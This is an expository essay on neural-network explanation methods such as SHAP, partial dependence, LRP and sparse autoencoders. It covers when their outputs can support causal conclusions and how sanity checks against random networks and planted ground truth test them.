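The noise has a standard deviation of 10, 15% of the patients have diabetes, and what they eat has nothing to do with whether they have it. Now take patients with a glucose reading of 130. The formula implies these probabilities of diabetes:

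| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| 20 grams | 99% |
| 60 grams | 21% |
| 100 grams | below 0.1% |

A large breakfast can raise blood sugar, so a high reading after one is weaker evidence of diabetes. For the same reading, an accurate network must therefore lower its prediction of diabetes as breakfast gets larger, and Shapley values reflect this by giving carbohydrate a negative relevance. Interpreting that relevance as a causal effect would lead to the false conclusion that eating a large breakfast helps prevent diabetes.

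Glucose is a collider in this example, meaning an effect of two other variables. Once we know a collider's value, its causes become informative about each other, even if they are otherwise unrelated. We have to know already what causes what to see that breakfast isn't protective. In other data, something with a negative score could really prevent a disease.

Martin and Haufe consider it implausible that any combination of purely observational information could eliminate this bias. They propose adding causal knowledge to the calculation. Ordinary Shapley values measure how the prediction changes when we learn one input after observing some of the others. Their version, cc-Shapley, measures the change after setting those other inputs by intervention. If someone sets a patient's glucose directly, its value no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so carbohydrate scores zero because learning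 how much the patient ate at breakfast doesn't change the probability of diabetes.

This removes the false association, but the researcher has to supply the causal graph. The scores also don't measure causal effects. Glucose still gets a positive relevance score because it is informative about diabetes, although in this graph it is an effect of the disease.

### The activation pattern

There is a way to avoid flagging x₂ without a causal graph. In 2014 Haufe and other researchers proposed the activation pattern, which converts the weights of a linear model using the covariances of its inputs (a covariance measures how much two variables vary together):

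a = Σw

Here w is the list of weights and Σ is the table of covariances. The result for each input equals its covariance with the model's output. In the example from Wilming and colleagues, x₁ has a variance of 1.8 (1 from the outcome and 0.8 from noise), x₂ has a variance of 0.5, and their covariance is 0.506. So

a₁ = 1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91

a₂ = 0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0

Raising x₂ alone lowers the output. But in the data, a high x₂ usually comes with a high x₁, which raises the output, and the two effects cancel exactly. The weights show how the output responds to each input, whereas the pattern shows how each input varies with the output, so the pattern gives x₂ a value of zero. M-plots also show no effect for x₂, for the same reason.

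Researchers in brain imaging use the method because a classifier's weights can reflect both brain activity and correlations among its inputs. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for example, applies the formula to classifiers trained on connections between brain regions.

One limit of the pattern is that it considers inputs one at a time. Martin and Haufe object that such measures can miss information that exists only in combinations of inputs. In the staircase network, for instance, neither switch covaries with the lamp if each is on half the time, independently of the other.

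The other limit, which matters more for questions about causes, is that a covariance still measures only association. The pattern gives x₁ a score of 0.91 even though changing x₁ does not affect the outcome. In the protein example, it gives a score of 0.6 in all three worlds.

### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute about how Shapley values should handle absent inputs also centres on whether an explanation should account for correlations in the data. Filling in an absent input with values from other patients ignores those correlations, while averaging over patients who share the present inputs accounts for them.

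Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the definition that ignores correlations because they think dropping an input should count as an intervention. They point out that SHAP's theoretical justification uses the definition that accounts for correlations, but its software approximates this with the one that ignores them. They argue that the approximation was right and that attempts to improve it made it worse.

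Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They call explanations that ignore correlations "true to the model" and those that account for them "true to the data". In their experiment with a model that predicts deaths, the values that account for correlations assigned importance to body mass index even though the model did not use it, as happened with the unused pulse in the hospital example.

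"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends explanations that are true to the model for someone who has been refused a loan. It tests this with a model trained on real loan records to predict defaults. Each applicant's inputs were ranked by both kinds of Shapley value, and up to ten were set to their averages, starting from the top of the ranking. The predicted risk fell much further with the values that ignore correlations, because the other kind can give credit to inputs that the model doesn't use, and changing those inputs can't change its prediction.

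For biological discovery, they recommend being true to the data. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They fitted a linear model that tends to give weight to only one gene in each correlated group. The values that account for correlations spread the credit over the whole group, so they recovered more of the 40 genes.

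The gene experiment is less helpful for causal questions than it looks. The simulation ensured that the genes caused the response, that the response didn't affect the genes, and that no hidden variable affected both. Under those conditions, finding the genes associated with the response is a good way to look for causes. In real patients, any of these conditions could fail, and an explanation that is true to the data would then reproduce a misleading association.

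Neither definition settles the earlier examples. The two definitions always agree when there is only one input, as in the protein network. Both give 0.6 at x = 1 in all three worlds. Respecting correlations does not remove the suppressor either. For the case (1, 1), the Shapley values change from 0.70 and −0.71 to about 0.31 and −0.32, so x₂ still gets as much credit as x₁ in size. Neither definition provides an explanation that is true to the world, which is what someone who wants to know about causes needs.

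### Whether being right about the model is enough

Defenders of these methods can reply that flagging x₂ isn't an error, because the network does use it. If the sensor that measures x₂ got stuck at zero, accuracy would fall from 97% to 87%. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) describes a consensus that importance should at least be related to predictive power, and by that standard x₂ should receive a score. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025) add in *Disentangled Feature Importance* that when inputs depend on one another, the right definition of importance depends on the goal.

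Some of the people behind the tools are careful to claim no more than this. Scott Lundberg, one of the creators of SHAP, wrote *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights* with Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. The guide recommends SHAP for explaining what a model does, but warns against assuming that it shows what to change in order to change outcomes.

Haufe and colleagues answer that users rarely want to know only about the model. People use explanations to check models and data, make scientific discoveries and choose interventions. They argue that in all three cases, people assume that any input with a nonzero score is associated with the outcome, which they call the statistical association property. Permutation importance, partial dependence, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, LRP and counterfactual explanations all lack this property.

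One example is a hiring model that gives weight to a protected attribute such as sex. The model may be using sex to predict how well someone will work, or to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from another input, which could make its decisions fairer. An auditor who sees only the score can't tell which.

They also give an example in which it is unclear what "using an input" means. Suppose x₁ = y − x₂, where x₂ is unrelated to y. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which equals y exactly. Raising x₂ by 1 inside the model raises the output by 1. Raising x₂ by 1 in the world lowers x₁ by 1, so the output doesn't change. Both are interventions on x₂, but an analysis of the model shows only the result of the first.

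Agreement can make the misunderstanding worse. The network always uses a suppressor in the same way, so an explanation method may highlight it consistently. Haufe and colleagues warn that users may then conclude that the suppressor carries essential information about the outcome. A common test of explanations is to remove a highly scored input and check whether accuracy falls, and the suppressor passes this test because removing it lowers accuracy.

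This critique is convincing about scientific discovery but goes too far as a general standard. An engineer deciding which sensors to maintain needs to know about x₂, and a method with the statistical association property would leave it out. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may want to know which inputs a model uses so that she can drop the rest.

The property is not enough for choosing interventions, because x₁ is associated with the outcome but changing it has no effect. It isn't strictly necessary either. The treatment that cures type B patients has no association with recovery in the records, so a method with the property would have to score it zero. A hospital that chose treatments by this standard would leave a quarter of those patients uncured, though such exact cancellation is probably rare.

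## When a fitted network can support a causal claim

Suppose the network in the aspirin example gets a second input, the severity of the headache. If it fits well, it will output the recovery rate in each of the four groups. Partial dependence then weights these rates by how common mild and severe headaches are, the same calculation that gave recovery rates of 70% with aspirin and 55% without. So the partial dependence plot shows the true effect of 15 points, if severity is the only confounder. The network with aspirin as its only input gave an effect of −12 points.

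### Partial dependence as an adjustment formula

This is not a coincidence. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out that the formula for partial dependence is the same as the one Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data. Call the suspected cause X, the outcome Y and all the network's other inputs C. The derivation starts by splitting the population according to C, which is always allowed:

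E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ E[Y | do(X = x), C = c] × P(C = c | do(X = x))

If changing X doesn't change C, the weights are just the shares of each c in the ordinary population:

= Σ E[Y | do(X = x), C = c] × P(C = c)

If C accounts for all confounding, cases that have the same C and happen to have X = x show what would happen to the others if someone set X to x:

= Σ E[Y | X = x, C = c] × P(C = c)

And if the network fits well, its output f(x, c) is the average outcome for those cases:

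= Σ f(x, c) × P(C = c) = PD(x)

Pearl's back-door criterion states the two causal conditions in terms of a graph. No variable in C may be an effect of X, and C must block every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. The graph has to come from outside the data, for example from medical knowledge or the order of events.

Adjusting for one confounder can also introduce a new bias. Suppose stress makes headaches worse and makes people more likely to take aspirin, while old age makes headaches worse and slows recovery. Severity still has to be in C, but it is now a collider, an effect of both stress and age. Among people with equally bad headaches, the stressed ones therefore tend to be younger. They take more aspirin and recover faster, which makes aspirin look more effective than it is. Adding either stress or age to C removes this bias.

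The formula also needs enough variation in the data. If everyone with a severe headache had taken aspirin, the data would contain no outcomes for such people without it. The network would still predict an outcome for that case, and the partial dependence would include the prediction. Good fit therefore means predicting the average outcome correctly for every combination in the sum, which is a stronger requirement than high overall accuracy.

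*CAS* (2026), which proposes a causal alternative to SHAP scores, lists two more conditions. The intervention has to be well defined. "Lowering body mass index" is too vague, because people can do it through exercise, surgery or illness, and the effects on their health will differ. Researchers also have to specify whether one person's treatment can affect another's outcome, as when vaccinating one person protects others.

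Because C consists of all the network's other inputs, choosing the inputs means choosing what to adjust for. Someone who only wants good predictions will usually include every available variable, but doing so can be a serious mistake when the question is causal.

Zhao and Hastie use the method to study how air pollution affects house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that pollution doesn't cause any of the other recorded variables, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these variables account for all confounding. They fit three types of model (none of them a neural network, but the formula needs only a model's outputs). The three partial dependence plots broadly agree, suggesting that prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then fall. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the fall is causal or the result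 of remaining confounding. They are right to do so, since the same confounding would affect all three models.

In a later talk, *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables …”*, Zhao (2024) adds that the no-confounding condition holds automatically if the model's own prediction replaces Y, because only the inputs affect the prediction. The same plot can therefore show a definite causal effect on the prediction, and an effect on the real-world outcome only under conditions such as no confounding.

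### When a nonzero effect indicates a direct cause

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when changing a model's input reveals whether that input directly causes the outcome. They switch an input from 0 to 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the output over all cases. This average equals the input's partial dependence value at 1 minus its value at 0.

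They prove that the average is nonzero for direct causes and zero for all other inputs, under four conditions. The model must match the probabilities in the data exactly, there must be no unobserved variables, no input may be an effect of the outcome, and the statistical independences in the data must be exactly those the causal graph implies. The last condition rules out exact cancellations. For example, when each switch of the staircase lamp is on half the time, each has an average effect of zero even though it is a direct cause.

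With unobserved causes, other inputs, such as suppressor variables, can get nonzero effects too. Cheng and colleagues suggest discarding inputs that are statistically independent of the outcome, which removes suppressors. But the treatment that cured only type B patients was also independent of the outcome, so the test is safe only if such cancellations don't occur.

### Direct and total effects

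Suppose X affects Y only through a third variable M, called a mediator. For example, salt in the diet might raise blood pressure, which damages the heart. In invented units, let

M = 3X + noise

Y = 2M + noise

Raising salt intake, X, by 1 raises M by 3 and therefore Y by 6. But a network that gets both X and M as inputs will learn to output 2M, because X adds no information about Y once M is known. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Shapley values with a fixed baseline, permutation importance, partial dependence and single-input removal all give X a score of zero. A doctor who relied on their agreement would wrongly conclude that salt is harmless.

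Zero is the correct direct effect of X, which is its effect with M held fixed, but the total effect, which includes the route through M, is 6. A network with only X as an input would output 6X, and the same analyses would recover the total effect.

An M-plot of the original network also gives 6, because in real cases M rises by 3 for each unit of X. It might therefore seem better than partial dependence, but the aspirin example shows the opposite:

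| Example | M-plot | Partial dependence | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin, with severity as the other input | −12 points | +15 points | +15 points |
| X, with M as the other input | +6 | 0 | +6 |

The M-plot fails in the aspirin example because severity is a confounder, and partial dependence misses the total effect of X because M is a mediator. To choose between the two methods, a researcher has to know which input causes the other. The researcher can't learn this from the networks' accuracy, because both networks fit their data perfectly.

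Direct and total effects can have opposite signs. In the Boston data, houses farther from the main employment centres cost more on average. But when Zhao and Hastie hold the other attributes fixed, their model predicts that prices fall with distance, mainly near the centres. A plausible explanation is that people like living near work but dislike the crime, which tends to be higher there.

### Starting from the question

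Freiesleben and colleagues propose a procedure for learning about the world from a fitted model. A researcher states the question mathematically and asks whether she could answer it with a perfect predictor. If she couldn't, analysing an imperfect one won't help. If she could, she designs an analysis that would extract the answer from a perfect predictor, applies it to the fitted model, and estimates the uncertainty in the result.

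Their example asks what mathematics grade to expect from a student with a given grade in Portuguese. The network also uses many other attributes, so the right analysis is an M-plot, which averages the network's outputs over students with that Portuguese grade. On the Portuguese scale of 0 to 20, the expected mathematics grade rises clearly between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17. Few students have grades outside that range, and the estimates there are very uncertain. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network rather than the averaging, because different training data would have produced a different network. The confidence intervals assume that networks trained on many such datasets would be right on average, an assumption that Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

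The answer is an association. It doesn't show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve students' mathematics, because diligent students may do well in both subjects. Asking what we could learn from a perfect predictor would have revealed this problem before anyone trained a network. It would also have stopped the researcher from trying to infer from 0.6x whether a protein worsens a disease.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three situations in which a predictive model can support causal conclusions. In one, the inputs are causally independent of each other and cause the outcome. In another, the back-door criterion holds. In the third, researchers train the model on both observational and experimental data, using methods that keep its predictions accurate under interventions.

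### Building causal assumptions into the analysis

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network itself as a causal model. Their score for setting an input to a value α is

E[output | do(xᵢ = α)] − the average of this quantity over all values of xᵢ

Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs don't cause one another, but they allow a hidden variable to affect several of them. Under that assumption, the first term is partial dependence, which they approximate to save computing time. X therefore still scores zero in the mediator example. They say they aren't trying to discover the causal structure of the data.

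One criticism of integrated gradients is that an input's score depends on the values of the other inputs. For the function ab with a baseline of (2, 2), a = 3 gets a score of 3.5 when b is 5 and 51 when b is 100. I don't think this is a flaw. Raising a increases the output more when b is large, and someone asking about a particular case would want to know that.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) captures indirect effects by adding connections between a network's inputs wherever a known causal graph has an arrow. During part of the training, the network computes inputs such as M from their causes instead of reading them from the data, and is penalized when the computed values differ from the real ones. In the mediator example, it would learn that M is about 3X, so changing X by 1 would change the output by 6. The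 method requires at least part of the true graph and assumes no hidden confounders.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, leave the network alone and change how Shapley values treat absent inputs. When an input is present, its value comes from an intervention, and the absent inputs respond as the causal graph says they would. Take a case with X = 1 and M = 4, for which the network outputs 8, and suppose that both inputs have an average of zero. The scores for X and M are:

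| Shapley value | If X causes M | If M causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring correlations | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| Averaging over real cases | 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Causal, all orders | 3, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Causal, causes always before effects | 6, 2 | 0, 8 |

The data could be identical in both columns. Only the causal versions distinguish them, and they do so because the researcher specifies which column applies.

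The version that averages over all orders gives X a score of 3, half of its total effect, because X gets no credit in orders where M comes first. Always putting causes before their effects gives X the full 6. But the scores then depend on arrows that carry no influence. In the staircase network, each switch normally gets 0.25 when the lamp is on. Declaring that the first switch comes before the second changes the scores to 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second.

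Another approach separates what a variable adds from what it passes on. Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a relay race in which the second runner receives the baton late and then loses more time herself. If X and the noise in M each have variance 1, the output 2M has variance 40, of which X accounts for 36 and the noise in M for 4. This method also requires a graph without hidden confounders.

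*Causal SHAP* (2025) obtains its graph from algorithms that search the data for causal structure. This helps when nobody knows the graph, but the algorithms rely on assumptions. The first, PC, infers arrows from patterns of statistical independence and normally assumes that there are no hidden confounders. With data on only X and M, it couldn't determine which causes the other.

Neural causal models, the networks Xia and colleagues use to represent each variable's causes, can show whether an assumed causal graph is informative enough to estimate an effect from the data. A researcher builds the graph into two such models and fits both to the same records, making the effect as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other. If the results match, the graph and the data determine the effect. If they differ, the researcher needs stronger assumptions or an experiment. This comparison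 is more useful than a single estimate because it shows when the data can't answer the question, though it can't show that the graph is wrong.

### Learning from experiments

Experiments can replace some of these assumptions. If a coin flip decides who takes aspirin, nothing else influences that choice, so there is no confounding to remove. A network with aspirin as its only input would then learn recovery rates of about 70% with aspirin and 55% without. But randomising aspirin doesn't make a network's dependence on other inputs causal, and adding an input that aspirin affects could still hide part of aspirin's benefit.

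Real experiments on every input are rarely possible, so *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on simulated ones. The researchers generate many artificial datasets from causal models they wrote, so they know the effect of every intervention. The network learns to predict these effects from the observational data alone, and can then estimate the effect of each input in a new dataset.

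In simulations with five inputs, linear effects and non-normal noise, its estimates correlated at 0.98 with the true effects, compared with 0.51 for SHAP. It also detected the effect of an upstream cause, like X in the mediator example, which SHAP largely missed. With normally distributed noise, where several causal structures can fit the data equally well, its correlation fell to 0.79.

Flaxman and colleagues prove that, in such cases, a network trained this way can do no better than average the effects over the structures that fit, weighted by how common they were in training. Suppose the two simple protein worlds were equally common, and the protein's effect is 0.6 in one and 0 in the other. The ideal estimate is then 0.3, which is wrong in both. The method still relies on assumptions, but they are now in the simulator, where a user is less likely to notice them.

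The tests on real data are less impressive. Flaxman and colleagues took a marketing experiment and added a column that was the outcome plus noise. Changing that column has no effect on the outcome, but FADO estimated an effect of about one standard deviation of the outcome. Across 124 randomised trials, its estimates of the treatment effect correlated at 0.85 with the trials' own results. But in a randomised trial, the plain association between treatment and outcome already estimates the effect, so this test doesn't show that FADO can distinguish an effect from an association.

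### Looking inside a network that estimates an effect

Researchers can also use a network as one part of a causal analysis and then check whether it performs that part correctly. Conan (2025), in *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich, does this for targeted minimum loss-based estimation (TMLE). TMLE uses one model to predict the outcome and another to predict who gets the treatment, then uses the second to correct the first. Conan trained a single network to make both predictions from ten patient characteristics, one of which was a strong confounder. The data were synthetic, so the true effect was known.

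A linear probe on the network's activations explained 95% of the confounder's variance in the first layer and 69% in the last layer that the two predictions shared. Conan then switched off the 10% of neurons in a layer that mattered most to the probe. This changed the estimated treatment effect substantially, and much more than switching off random neurons or the least important ones did.

The probe result is weak evidence by itself, because the confounder was an input and a probe might well recover it from an untrained network too. The ablation result is better evidence that the effect estimate depends on neurons carrying the confounder, although switching neurons off can put the network into states it never normally reaches. This is a useful check on whether the network adjusts for a measured confounder, but it can't detect an unmeasured one. Conan acknowledges that there is not yet an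 established way to use such findings to correct the estimate or its confidence interval.

### What agreement can still do

Once a researcher has defended a causal graph, agreement can help to catch mistakes in carrying out the analysis. The aspirin effect, for example, can also be calculated without predicting recovery at all. Only 20% of people with mild headaches took aspirin, so each of them stands in for five people, and each aspirin taker with a severe headache stands in for 1.25:

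(18 / 0.2 + 40 / 0.8) / 200 = 0.70

The same calculation for those who took nothing gives 0.55. With a table this small, the two methods must agree. With dozens of inputs, one method depends on a network that predicts recovery and the other on a network that predicts who takes aspirin. A poor fit in either network can make the results differ. If they do, the researcher has reason to look for a badly trained network, a miscoded input or a group in which hardly anyone took aspirin. But if there were a second, unrecorded confounder, neither method would adjust for it, and both could give the same wrong answer.

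Relevance scores can also expose mistakes. In the marketing data, SHAP ranked the disguised copy of the outcome first. Anyone who knew what that column contained would have seen at once that it didn't belong among the inputs.

Agreement can also help researchers decide what to test. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls scores based on association "hypothesis-generating hints" at best, and Zhao and Hastie recommend following up partial dependence plots with a better-designed study. Good hints are valuable when experiments are expensive, as in American clinical trials, for which Conan cites an average cost of $36,500 per patient. If several analyses and several refitted networks all point to the same input, a trial of that input is less likely to be testing a quirk of one method or one training run.

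A shortlist based only on high scores would still leave out some of the best candidates. In the mediator example, it would include blood pressure but not salt, although salt may be much easier to change. Researchers should therefore also ask what causes the highest-scoring inputs, and consider testing those causes even if every analysis scored them zero.

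## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers usually can't check an explanation of a neural network against the correct one, because they don't know what the correct one is. They get around this by building tests with a ground truth, an answer they know in advance. The simplest way is to use a network in which there is nothing to find. They can also plant a pattern in the data, or try their methods on a machine that engineers already understand.

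### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds of saliency map. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the maps after each step. If a map looks the same without the learned weights, it can't be showing what the network learned.

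In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image, because the shuffled labels had no real connection to the images. Its maps should therefore differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradient maps changed a great deal in both tests. Guided backpropagation works like the gradient, except that it discards negative values on the backward pass through each ReLU. Its maps barely changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

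Results for gradient times input and integrated gradients were mixed. With many layers randomized, people could still see the outline of a bird in the maps, and the scores kept roughly the same ranking by absolute value. But their signs were scrambled, so the signed rank correlation between the original and new scores fell to zero almost immediately. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input, which gives black pixels a score of zero in every network when the baseline is black. Two such methods will agree that the black background of a handwritten digit doesn't matter, even when the network has learned nothing.

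A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that the output of methods that don't modify the gradient during backpropagation does change when the weights are randomized.

### Why some relevance maps barely change

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has many variants. In one popular variant, a neuron passes its relevance down only to neurons that made a positive contribution, in proportion to its size. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and that each neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the one directly below it and 40% to the other. A researcher wants one map for the answer "cat", which starts with all the relevance in the first neuron, and one for "dog", which starts with all of it in the second:

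| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.504, 0.496 | 0.496, 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.5002, 0.4998 | 0.4998, 0.5002 |

The difference between the two maps shrinks by a factor of five at each layer. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) prove in *When Explanations Lie* that, under fairly mild conditions, a similar shrinking occurs whenever no layer passes down a negative share. The map then depends mostly on the early layers, and the last layer, which distinguishes cat from dog, has little effect on it.

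Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron passes down 0.6 and 0.8, and the second passes down −0.8 and 0.6, the two maps stay at right angles however many layers there are. The gradient and the basic LRP rule include negative values and don't have the problem. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, doesn't have it either.

Sixt and colleagues checked this on 200 photographs with two large image classifiers. They compared each map for the correct answer with a map for a randomly chosen answer, on a scale where 1 means identical. The affected methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive-only rule gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel".

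They suggest that few people had noticed because most test photographs contain a single object, so a map that highlights the object looks right whatever produced it. They also found a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code that had made guided backpropagation look worse than it is. Guided backpropagation's maps ignore the later layers but change when the early layers are random.

The affected methods include several LRP variants, guided backpropagation and PatternAttribution, which their inventors justified in different ways. Agreement between two of them may reflect only what the early layers respond to. A randomisation test can expose this, but passing one is weak evidence that a method is right.

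### Sparse autoencoders and random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a layer's activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, another language model described 100 features and then used each description to judge which marked words would activate the feature. Accurate judgements count as a sign that a feature is interpretable.

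In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smallest model the trained version did noticeably better. A control that gave every word new random numbers each time it occurred scored close to chance.

The descriptions for the random models may have been correct. A random network still receives real words and passes on a distinct pattern for each, so a feature can respond to one particular word. Heap and colleagues found a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, even these features responded to only one or a few words. So the trained models contained something extra that the usual score didn't detect.

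In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activity with planted features. They chose 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions as the features and generated the activity from about 20 of them at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activity. But three of them found only 7–9% of the planted directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the best found 43%. When every feature was equally common, one design found 99.9% of the directions and another found just 3 of the 3,200, although it still accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

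They also trained autoencoders on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, and compared them with versions in which some parts were random and fixed, or had to stay close to random starting values:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
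| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

This is also a test of agreement among four measures that work quite differently, the last of which involves interventions on the model. The second column suggests that high scores on all four are easy to get, which would make their agreement in the first column weaker support for the features than it might seem on its own.

The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the partly random versions still learn. In one version, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. A direction that started at right angles to a true feature could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 means the two point the same way. So that version may have found some real structure.

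### A significance test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment with a language model. It gives 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT with random weights and finds internal activity that correlates with whether the review was positive. If a researcher tests hundreds of correlations and accepts any that would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, about one in twenty will pass even when no real relationship exists. The standard correction for multiple tests removes this error.

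A probe trained on the same random network also predicts the sentiment of reviews better than chance, and the correction doesn't explain this. A random network scrambles the words of a review but keeps some of the information in them, so a probe can learn some of what distinguishes "wonderful" from "dreadful" without any help from BERT's training.

The paper's remedy is to compare the trained network with many random ones instead of with guessing. A researcher chooses a score, such as the accuracy of a probe, and computes it for the trained network. She then makes B copies of the network with random weights, repeats the whole analysis on each, and calculates

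p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

Suppose the probe is right 80% of the time on the trained network, and 3 of 100 random networks do as well or better. Then the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. This is the probability of ranking so high if the trained network were just another random one.

If none of the B random networks scores as high as the trained one, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), because a trained network that was no different from the others would still have a 1 in B + 1 chance of ranking first. This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 20 random networks it is 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and with 100 it is 0.0099. A researcher who tests twelve layers and applies the simplest correction for multiple tests needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, which takes at least 239 random networks.

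*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were. Much of this information comes with the words themselves.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, the paper used a small Pythia model and kept its embeddings, the lists of numbers that initially represent each word. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers on top of them reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly so by the end.

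The third case shows why the choice of random network matters. Randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while randomising everything except the embeddings tests whether the later layers added anything to them.

One could run the same test on agreement, using the correlation between two methods as the score. If the methods agree for algebraic reasons, as gradient times input and integrated gradients do on some networks, all B random networks will score as high as the trained one. Then p = (1 + B)/(B + 1) = 1, so even someone who doesn't know the algebra can detect the problem.

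A small p-value doesn't make an explanation correct. The pneumonia networks would probably have differed from random ones in how they used asthma, since they had learned the misleading pattern from the records.

### Patterns planted in data

To find out whether a method picks out the right inputs, researchers can generate data in which they decide which inputs are related to the outcome. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) did this in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, with images of 8 × 8 pixels in two classes. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

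image = λ₁ × signal × class + λ₂ × distractor × random number + λ₃ × noise

The class is 1 or −1. The signal has two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners, and the distractor has two, in the upper left and upper right. The upper right corner is therefore a suppressor, which a model can use to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of several signal strengths, trained linear classifiers on them, and scored how well each method ranked the signal pixels above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the strongest signal, the classifiers were almost always right. The activation pattern, which uses the covariance of each input with the output, scored close to 1. SHAP and LRP did moderately well, while LIME and shuffling stayed around 0.6.

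Shuffling, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Anchors (which looks for a small set of inputs sufficient to fix a prediction) all gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Shuffling and LRP gave it much more than the lower left corner, where the signal appears without a distractor. These methods have little in common mathematically, and they include an indirect analysis and a relevance analysis. Yet their results are wrong in the same way, at least for a reader who wants to know which pixels are related to the class.

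Even the benchmark's correct answer doesn't identify causes of the class, because the class determines the signal pixels. A benchmark with planted associations can test causal claims only if the planted inputs also cause the outcome. The simulations by Flaxman and colleagues meet this condition, and SHAP did poorly on them.

### Shapes in noisy images

Linear classifiers are a limited test of methods intended for neural networks, so Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) built *XAI-TRIS*, a set of harder problems with 64 × 64 pixel images. Each image contains one or both of two tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, on a noisy background. In one problem, the network has to tell a T from an L in any position and rotation. In another, both shapes are always present, each lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match, which is XOR again, so neither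 shape is informative alone.

They tested 16 explanation methods on three kinds of model, each of which classified at least 80% of images correctly. One of their measures is the share of a method's total importance that falls on the shapes:

share = importance on the shape's pixels / importance on all pixels

A method that assigns all importance to part of a shape still gets the maximum score. This is sensible because a network may need only part of the shape.

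No method was best throughout. Most did worse when the researchers smoothed the background noise, which correlated neighbouring pixels and allowed background pixels to act as suppressors. In several of these cases, a simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods. The filter uses only the image, so its output doesn't depend on the network. It probably did well because the shape had the sharpest edges in images with smooth backgrounds. The result suggests that a map can highlight the right object without showing how the network recognised it.

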